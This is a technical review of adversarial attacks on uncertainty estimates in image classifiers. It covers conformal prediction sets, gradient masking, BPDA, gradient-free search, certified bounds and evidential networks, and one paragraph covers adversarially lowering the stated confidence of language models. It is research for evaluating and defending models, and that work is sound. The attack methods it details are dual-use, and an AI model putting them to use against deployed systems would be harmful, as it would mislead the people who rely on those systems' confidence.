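A conformal predictor returns a set of labels instead of one label. Its designer chooses an error rate $\alpha$, say 10%, and the method guarantees that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty.

The guarantee comes from a calibration set, which consists of labelled images that the model didn't train on. Suppose there are 99 of them. The program records the score that the model gives to the true label of each and takes the 90th largest of these scores as the threshold $\tau$. For a new image $x$ with class scores $f_k(x)$, the prediction set and its size are

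$$\Gamma(x)=\{k: f_k(x)\ge\tau\},\qquad |\Gamma(x)|=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[f_k(x)\ge\tau\big].$$

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of reaching the threshold. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large prediction sets.

The size is a sum of steps, one for each label, so its gradient is zero at nearly every image.

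An attacker might try to push the true label out of the prediction set, which breaks the guarantee. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) builds its defence against this goal. An attacker might instead use an underconfidence attack, which makes the sets too large to be useful. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) designed one called OPSA (optimal size attack) in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*.

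### Counting with sigmoids

Bao and colleagues replace each step with a sigmoid, $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (2021) had used the same replacement to train networks that need smaller sets, and went back to the hard threshold after training. In the attack, the score of the true class $y$ also takes the place of the defender's threshold:

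$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}s\left(\frac{f_k(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)}{T}\right).$$

The temperature $T$ sets how gradual each step is. When $T$ is very low, the sum counts the classes that score higher than the true one, plus a constant 0.5 for the true class itself. A set that contains the true label must also contain every label with a higher score, so pushing the true label down the ranking forces such a set to grow. The attacker needs to know the true label, but not $\tau$ or the error rate.

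An example with ten classes shows the effect of the temperature. The true class has a score of 5, one rival has 4, and the other eight have 0. If the threshold is the true class's score, the prediction set contains one label.

| $T$ | Soft count | Slope for the rival at 4 | Slope for each class at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | $2\times10^{-21}$ |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.197 | 0.007 |
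| 10 | 4.00 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

At $T=0.001$ the sigmoid is so sharp that the computer rounds every slope to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow, just as with the hard count. At $T=10$ the gradient is usable, but the soft count is 4 when the set holds only one label, because each class far below the threshold adds almost 0.4.

This can make the attacker prefer the wrong change. Suppose one allowed change raises the rival from 4 to 6, which puts a second label in the set, and another raises each of the eight trailing classes from 0 to 1, which adds no labels. At $T=10$, the first change raises the soft count by 0.05 and the second by 0.19, so the attacker picks the second. At $T=1$, the gains are 0.46 and 0.09, so it picks the first.

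In the experiments, however, high temperatures worked well. Against a CIFAR-100 network that Bao and colleagues had trained to resist the attack, the average set had 22.06 labels at $T=0.001$, 29.35 at 0.1, 33.30 at 1 and 33.50 at 10. Higher temperatures made no further difference. The formula predicts this plateau, because a very soft sigmoid is almost a straight line. The attack then raises the average score relative to the true class's score, and the temperature changes only the length of the gradient, which has little effect on the updates made by their optimiser, Adam.

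The trailing classes probably mattered more in the experiment than in the ten-class example. A set of 33 labels means the defender's threshold lies far below the top scores, so raising the score of the thirtieth-ranked class can enlarge the set.

Low temperatures can work better in training. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) reports stronger results for its method when $T$ is small. One likely reason is that a training step averages over many images, some of which have scores near the threshold. An attacker has only one image, and its scores may all be too far from the threshold to produce a gradient.

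### The attacked calibration set

In Bao and colleagues' tests, the attack altered both the calibration images and the test images. Both groups therefore still came from the same source, so the guarantee held. The sets contained the true label about 90% of the time under every attack. The attack lowered the true labels' scores, which lowered the threshold and let more labels into the sets.

A defender would more often calibrate on unaltered images, and the same attack, which is meant to raise the uncertainty, could then lower it. Suppose an image gives its true class a score of 4 and three other classes scores of 2, 0 and $-1$. With a threshold of 1, the set contains the two labels that score above it. After the attack, the true class has a score of 0.5 and the others have 3, 0.6 and 0. If the defender recalibrates on attacked images and the threshold falls to 0.4, the set has three labels,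 including the true one. If the threshold stays at 1, the set has only one label, which is wrong, and the user sees a confident mistake.

The published set sizes therefore apply to a defender who knows the attack and has calibrated for it. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how the strength of the attack on the calibration images affects test-time coverage and gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance.

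### A small gain over ordinary PGD

Bao and colleagues compared OPSA with PGD on the label, giving each 10 steps and a radius of 8/255. They ran both attacks on networks adversarially trained with PGD, one of its variants (TRADES or MART), or OPSA itself. The table shows the average number of labels in a prediction set.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, OPSA | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, OPSA |
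|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 32.93 | 38.22 | 39.23 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 | 8.81 | 32.05 | 32.30 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 | 8.65 | 35.17 | 35.38 |
| OPSA | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 | 8.41 | 33.85 | 32.07 |

OPSA produced larger sets than PGD on the first three networks, but only by 0.6% to 4%, and PGD did better on the network trained against OPSA. Even OPSA's gains are uncertain, because the same attack at $T=1$ on the same type of CIFAR-100 network gave 33.30 labels in the temperature test and 32.07 in the main results. That difference is larger than OPSA's lead over PGD on any of the other three CIFAR-100 networks in the table. OPSA also used Adam, so the surrogate loss may not explain all of the gain.

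It makes sense that the two attacks do about equally well, because cross-entropy depends on the same differences between scores:

$$-\log p_y=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{f_k-f_y}\Big).$$

The two gradients differ once one rival class is far ahead. Suppose one class leads the true class by 6 and two others trail the true class by 1. The derivative of the cross-entropy is 0.996 with respect to the leader's score and 0.0009 with respect to each trailing class's score. With the sigmoids at $T=1$, the corresponding derivatives are 0.002 and 0.197, so the attack focuses on classes that haven't yet overtaken the true one. In practice, lowering the true class's score helps with both objectives, which may be why this difference matters so little.

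AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that researchers treat as a standard test of label robustness, was a poor test of uncertainty on these networks because it enlarged the sets less than PGD did. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, it lowered accuracy to 48.7%, slightly below PGD's 50.8%, but the sets had only 2.66 labels compared with 3.96. This may be because such software often stops attacking an image once the label is wrong, when the true class may still rank second.

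The networks in this comparison were also weak. The one trained with PGD classified only 48% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports 90% for its PGD-trained network. Liu and colleagues also used 100 steps of ordinary PGD to attack networks without adversarial training. The prediction sets grew from averages of 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100 to nearly all of the classes, so a loss designed to increase set size could enlarge them almost no further.

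Bao and colleagues illustrate their attack with a four-class example in which the prediction set has three labels both before and after the attack, although it appears to grow from two to three. Before the attack, the third class has exactly the same score as the true class, so any threshold that includes one also includes the other.

### Confidence stated in words

Language models can write their confidence into an answer, for instance as "80%". Because the number is sampled text, it changes in jumps, and an attacker has no direct gradient from the wording of a question to the stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched over wording instead. They lowered the average stated confidence by up to 30%, and the answers often changed too. Most of the defences they tried had little effect or made things worse. They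 worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now old models. They also tried only to lower the confidence, so it remains open how easily an attacker could make a model overstate it.

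## Telling a robust estimator from a failed attack

If an attack gets a rejected image past the 0.9 rule, the altered image proves that the estimator is vulnerable, however crude the gradient was. If the attack fails, the estimator may be robust, or the attacker may have searched badly. To separate the two, let $R^*(\epsilon)$ be the share of unfamiliar images that stay rejected under the best possible attack, that is, the share for which

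$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\max_y\; p(y\mid x+\delta)<\tau .$$

An evaluator can only measure $R(\epsilon)$, the share that stays rejected under one particular attack, and this share is never lower than the true rate $R^*(\epsilon)$. Because the definition of $R^*$ doesn't involve gradients, gradient masking can raise the measured rate without changing the true rate.

### Signs that the gradient is at fault

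Athalye and colleagues sort masked gradients into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or a numerical fault such as overflow. Stochastic gradients come from a randomised model, where a single draw gives a poor estimate of the gradient. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running an optimisation loop on each image. Seven of nine defences at a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the seventh partially.

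One of the seven defenses randomly switched off units at prediction time, and its designers had tested it with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0% at a radius of 0.031. They also applied a stricter criterion, under which an attack succeeds only if the model is wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy was still below 10%. The same criterion would suit an attack on the uncertainty estimates of a randomized model.

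They list five signs of masking, and cases from the earlier sections show most of them:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One step does more harm than many | An iterative attack could have taken the same step | Carbone and colleagues' clothing classifier with variational inference: 83.4% accuracy under FGSM, 91.6% under PGD |
| An attack without access to the model does better | Full access can only help | Bradshaw and colleagues' model erred more on images made for another network |
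| An attack with no limit on the change still fails | With enough change, any classifier can be fooled | Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same model failed on 381 of 1,000 digits |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient fails | The gradient should find those changes too | Random signs did more harm than FGSM in most of Carbone and colleagues' tests |
| A larger radius doesn't help | The larger region contains the smaller one | Zeng and colleagues' ensemble, below |

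The third sign also works for uncertainty. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 lets the attacker replace a letter with any digit, so the rejection rate must fall to zero for any model that accepts at least one image. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not appear in every case, so the absence of these signs proves little.

### Replacing a step on the backward pass only

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues use the surrogate from the first section that replaces the blocked operation only when computing derivatives. They call it backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The simplest case is a preprocessing step $g$ that changes the image only slightly, such as JPEG compression. The attacker treats $g$ as the identity when differentiating:

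$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues used $x-k/10$, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, as the substitute for entry $k$. Rounding this up gives the code, although they write that rounding it down does. On a network without adversarial training, the designers' own attack left 50% accuracy at a radius of 0.031. BPDA left 1% at half that radius and 0% at the full radius.

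The substitute has to resemble the original, and above all its slope needs the right sign. If a program inverts every pixel and then rounds it to one of eight levels, the output falls as the pixel value rises, but the identity has a slope of $+1$. An attacker who uses the identity as the substitute gets every gradient sign wrong, so an attack meant to raise confidence lowers it, and the estimator looks very robust. Using $1-x$ as the substitute fixes this.

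Sign errors at a few pixels matter less, because a signed step still achieves 60% of the predicted gain if the signs are right for pixels that account for 80% of the total absolute derivative. The forward pass is exact, so the attacker can always check whether the real output is moving the right way.

A good way to test a substitute is to try it where the exact gradient is available. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) does this for a defence that applies random transformations to the image. It limits the defence to 21 differentiable transformations and compares attacks that use the exact gradient, a learned substitute and the identity function.

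BPDA can expose gradient masking, but a failed BPDA attack doesn't rule it out. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025), the models run an optimisation loop on each input and had seemed robust to white-box attacks. Replacing the loop with the identity when computing gradients revealed harmful directions that the loop's weak gradients had hidden. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by contrast, ordinary PGD always beat BPDA, which the paper interprets as a sign that the gradients were sound. But the comparison used only two images, and the original gradients may have been poor too, just better than BPDA's substitute.

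### Seven recommendations

After correcting the faulty evaluations of Bayesian networks, Feng and colleagues drew up recommendations for attacking such models. In short form:

1. If the model is random, attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Remove the softmax from the loss if the model already outputs probabilities.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers, but leave dropout and other random parts on.
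4. Watch the gradients throughout. In an attack on the label they should never vanish.
5. Increase the radius to see whether the model breaks, and check for masked gradients. If it still looks robust, attack a single network or a few fixed samples from the posterior.
6. If PGD fails, try AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for the whole system, for instance by targeting both the label and the uncertainty.

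Some of these need changing when the target is uncertainty. The first applies to label attacks, but an attacker who wants all the posterior samples to agree may do better with the average loss. The fourth is too strict, because the gradient of the entropy shrinks as the entropy approaches zero, so a vanishing gradient is a concern only while the entropy is still high. AutoAttack targets labels, so its failure would be weak evidence that the uncertainty estimate is robust.

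### What happened at larger radii

The fifth recommendation can be applied to Zeng and colleagues' own published results. They repeated their attack on house numbers at two larger radii. The table gives the percentage of images rejected at the 0.9 threshold.

| Estimator | No attack | Radius 0.016 | Radius 0.031 | Radius 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 53 | 39 | 59 | 76 |
| Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.016 | 93 | 65 | 48 | 42 |
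| Ensemble, adversarially trained at 0.031 | 98 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| DUQ | 100 | 72 | 13 | 4 |
| DUE | 95 | 81 | 80 | 82 |
| SNGP | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The ordinary ensemble rejected more images as the attacker gained more freedom. This can't be a property of the ensemble. Every change allowed at 0.016 is also allowed at 0.063, so $R^*(0.063)\le R^*(0.016)\le 39\%$, and the attack at the largest radius missed the best possible result by at least 37 percentage points. At both larger radii it even did worse than leaving the images alone. (The 43% in their other table wouldn't change the argument.)

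The likely cause is the single-step attack used on the ensembles, which moves every pixel by the full radius. Suppose there are two classes and the log-odds of the top class, after a step of size $t$ along the signed gradient, are $1.5+80t-2000t^2$. The top probability starts at 0.82 and reaches 0.906 at $t=0.016$, so the image passes. At $t=0.031$ it falls to 0.887. At $t=0.063$ it is 0.20, so the other class has probability 0.80 and the model rejects the image again. An attacker with a radius of 0.063 could have stopped at 0.02, but not with a single full-size step.

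An attack has an optimal step size rather than an optimal radius, although Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best radius varies by dataset. An attacker who tries several step sizes and keeps the best image for each input, including the original, never does worse with a larger radius. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring across attacks in the same way, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.

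The same single-step attack was used on the adversarially trained ensembles, and their rejection rates generally fell steadily as the radius grew. Training on one-step attacks may have made their confidence closer to linear over these distances. But on the letters, the ensemble trained at 0.2 rejected 52%, 47% and 57% at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the attack overshot there too. Even a steady fall doesn't show that an attack is close to optimal, and more steps might have lowered all of these figures.

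DUE's results are harder to interpret. Its rejection rate stayed at about 80% while the radius quadrupled. The rise from 80% to 82% contradicts the nesting argument if taken literally, but a difference that small could come from DUE's random draws. The mean entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.98 and then 0.93, so the attack was still having some effect, but it pushed almost no additional images across the threshold.

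The falling entropy helps to exclude two explanations. If the ten steps had been too small to use the larger radii, the results at all three radii would have differed only by noise. A gradient of exactly zero can't explain most of the failures, because repeating the entropy calculation from the DUE section at the largest radius shows that it could account for at most about a third of the images.

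This still doesn't prove that DUE is robust. Large steps may have overshot on some images while the greater radius helped on others, leaving the total unchanged. The attack may also have targeted a class whose confidence could never reach 0.9. Zeng and colleagues show a house number, a 4, that DUE classified as an airplane with more than 90% confidence at a radius of 0.031, so the attack worked on at least one image.

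A better test would take more, smaller steps and try all ten target classes. It could also start from a photograph that DUE accepts, with each pixel clipped to within 0.063 of the matching pixel in the house-number image. Clipping gives the allowed image closest to the photograph and requires no gradient.

DUQ's results are much less ambiguous. Its rejection rate fell from 72% to 13% and then 4% as the radius grew, so nearly all the house numbers have an altered version within 0.063 that passes the rule on DUQ's normalised distances. At the smallest radius, DUQ and DUE had similar rates, 72% and 81%, so a test at that radius alone would have missed the largest difference between them.

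### Searching without a gradient

One way to check a suspicious gradient is to attack without it. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) tried three alternatives to PGD for attacking the labels predicted by small Bayesian networks. One estimates each derivative from the change in the output after a small change in the input. Another trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian one and attacks the imitation. Yuan and colleagues call this second method BPDA, but unlike Athalye and colleagues' version, it never runs the original model during the attack.

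The third is a genetic algorithm. It draws random changes within the radius and scores each by the loss of the Bayesian network's prediction. It then picks random pairs, keeps the change with the higher loss from each pair, combines those it kept and randomly alters some of the results. After many rounds it returns the change with the highest loss.

On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept about 95% accuracy under PGD, but the genetic algorithm fooled them on up to 40% of the images that had withstood PGD. The imitation network also did considerably better than PGD, while estimated derivatives did about as well as PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic algorithm was again the strongest attack on these networks, by up to 30%, but PGD was slightly stronger on networks trained with the other inference methods.

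When an attack that ignores the gradient beats one that uses it, that is a sign of masking, so the 95% was clearly too high. It is less clear that the networks had no useful gradient. PGD ran for only five steps, and Yuan and colleagues describe it as estimating the average of the loss gradients, which is one of the faults Feng and colleagues later found in related code. The genetic algorithm scored the averaged prediction, so part of its advantage may come from a better objective. That would also explain why estimated derivatives didn't help, since they approximated the gradient of the same average loss that PGD used.

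A gradient-free search on an uncertainty estimate needs a graded score, such as the top probability or the entropy. If it scores candidates only by whether they pass the 0.9 rule, nearly all of them fail equally, and the search has no basis for choosing among them. Even with a graded score, a failed search doesn't show that the estimator is robust, because random changes explore very little of a space with hundreds of pixels.

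### Bounds that hold against every attack

A certificate bounds $R^*$ from the other side by giving a limit on the confidence that any allowed change can produce. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) calculates such limits for Gaussian process classifiers with two or more classes.

With two classes, the classifier averages a squashing function $\sigma$ over a normal distribution of scores. Blaas and colleagues first bound the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ over the whole allowed region $T$. They then cut the line of possible scores into intervals from $a_i$ to $b_i$. Because $\sigma$ never decreases, its value at the upper end of an interval is at least as large as anywhere else in it, so

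$$\max_{x\in T}p(x)\;\le\;\sum_i\sigma(b_i)\,\max_{x\in T}\int_{a_i}^{b_i}\mathcal N\big(f;\mu(x),v(x)\big)\,df .$$

Using the lower ends and minima instead gives a lower bound on the smallest probability. When $\sigma$ is the cumulative normal function, the calculation is simpler. Suppose the mean lies between 0.5 and 1.2 everywhere in the region and the variance between 0.1 and 0.6. The highest possible probability is then

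$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.2}{\sqrt{1+0.1}}\right)=0.87 ,$$

and the lowest is $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{1.6})=0.65$. No change within the region can flip the label or get the input past the 0.9 rule, whatever the attacker's method.

The bound can be too cautious, because the highest mean and the lowest variance may occur at different inputs. If the bound is 0.93 and the best attack reaches only 0.86, a stronger attack may still exist. Blaas and colleagues then split the region in two and calculate tighter bounds for each part, concentrating on the most promising parts. They prove that finitely many steps bring the bounds as close to the true extremes as the user wants. The user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

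They applied the method to a two-feature dataset, a spam dataset, and selected features of MNIST digits, and compared it with the attacks that Grosse and colleagues designed for Gaussian processes. In some settings the attacks gave misleading estimates of robustness. Classifiers trained with expectation propagation were more robust than those that used the Laplace approximation, which is usually a less accurate approximation of the posterior.

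Splitting limits the method to small problems. Halving the range of every pixel of a digit once would create $2^{784}$ regions, although the algorithm can discard many without splitting them. A longer paper, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021), also covers regression. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* gives an earlier bound that holds over the entire input space and limits how many features an attacker can change. But as Blaas and colleagues point out, this bound applies only to the mean score. It therefore can't rule out an underconfidence attack that works by raising the variance.

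None of this directly settles the question about DUE. Its Gaussian process operates on features instead of pixels, so one would first have to bound the features the deep network can produce from inputs within the radius.

### Evidential networks: a closed form for the uncertainty

Evidential networks make a useful comparison because they present none of the sampling problems. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class, and these define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its mean gives the prediction and its total shows how much evidence lies behind it:

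$$\bar p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c .$$

Dirichlet parameters of (90, 10) and (9, 1) both predict 0.9 for the first class, but the second pair represents a tenth as much evidence. Entropy, mutual information and the spread of the Dirichlet distribution all have exact formulas, so an attacker can differentiate them after one forward pass.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues tested whether the certainty of four such models still separated correct predictions from wrong ones after a PGD attack on the label. On CIFAR-10, PostNet's score on this measure fell from 98.7 to 56.2 at a Euclidean radius of 0.2 and to 7.8 at 0.5. The other three models' scores also fell sharply, although the attack didn't target uncertainty.

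These figures exaggerate the damage to the uncertainty estimates. The score is the area under a precision-recall curve, and its values make sense only if correct predictions count as the positive class. A random ranking then scores about the same as the model's accuracy. When an attack makes nearly every prediction wrong, the score falls sharply even if the ranking is no worse than before.

The detection tests by Kopetzki and colleagues provide better evidence. None of the models reliably detected attacked images, and one image of a frog, once altered, was classified as a deer or a bird with as much certainty as the original. Kopetzki and colleagues also designed attacks on the uncertainty estimates themselves, which made the models confident about unfamiliar data and uncertain about familiar data.

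Even an exact formula doesn't guarantee a usable gradient. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, study networks that set $\alpha_c=1+e_c$, where the evidence $e_c$ is a non-negative function of the raw output $o_c$. If $e_c=\max(0,o_c)$ and all the raw outputs for an image are negative, the evidence and its gradient are both zero. Pandey and colleagues show that the network can't learn from such images during training.

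An overconfidence attack would face the same problem, because it has to start from an unfamiliar image with no evidence for any class. PGD wouldn't change the image, and the network would seem perfectly robust. The attacker can get around this by raising the raw output $o_c$ until it turns positive. If the network uses $e_c=\exp(o_c)$ instead, the slope at $o_c=-5$ is 0.007, which is small but enough for a signed step.

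Evidential networks can also become harder to attack while remaining easy to differentiate. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt introduced evidential adversarial training in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026). During training, PGD searches for the input change that most disturbs the values $\log\alpha_c$, and the loss penalises the difference between the original and attacked values. If no $\log\alpha_c$ moves by more than $\rho$, each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho=0.1$, a top probability of 0.70 could rise to at most 0.855. But training doesn't guarantee any particular $\rho$, because PGD may miss the worst change.

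Sournac and colleagues compared the method with six others on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They measured uncertainty by the percentage of all images that a model accepts but gets wrong, averaged over all rejection rates. Averaged over unaltered and attacked images, the method had an accuracy of 71.84% and an uncertainty score of 6.52 (lower is better), compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for the best-balanced earlier method.

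Their checks are unusually thorough but still leave gaps. Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered the averaged accuracy only from 74.03% to 73.90%, yet AutoAttack lowered it to 71.83%. An attack can therefore stop improving with more steps and still fail on images where a different attack succeeds. They also varied the radius, but only up to 8/255, so this test couldn't show whether accuracy falls to zero at larger radii.

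AutoAttack probably made the uncertainty estimates look better than they are. In one setting, the new method kept 55.38% accuracy under AutoAttack and scored 10.70 on the uncertainty measure. With that many errors, a perfect ranking would score 9.95 and a random one 22.3. Plain adversarial training scored 12.32, also close to its optimum of 11.70. AutoAttack stops early, which leaves wrong answers with high entropy and makes them easy to tell from right ones. An attack that went on to lower the entropy, as PGD+ does, would be a harder test. Early stopping may also have weakened AutoAttack against prediction sets.

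Sournac and colleagues also removed the penalty, and the averaged accuracy fell to 20.11%. They conclude that the evidential loss alone isn't robust. But an average of 20.11% means that accuracy on unaltered images was at most about 40%, so the network had failed to learn the task properly even without an attack. The result is therefore little evidence about whether ordinary evidential networks are fragile.

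In these cases, estimators that are easier to differentiate are not reliably weaker. DUQ is easy to differentiate and let nearly all attacked inputs through at the largest radius, but SNGP, whose full prediction is harder to differentiate, let more through than DUQ at the smallest. The adversarially trained evidential networks have simple gradients and resisted attack better than most. An estimator is robust if its output changes little anywhere within the radius. A small gradient at the original image doesn't establish this, because the output may change sharply a short distance away.

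A blocked gradient gives little protection on its own. If a developer rounds a classifier's probabilities to two decimals, the gradient becomes zero at almost every image, and PGD returns those images unchanged. But rounding moves each probability by at most 0.005, so an attacker who differentiates the unrounded probabilities is almost exactly as successful as before.
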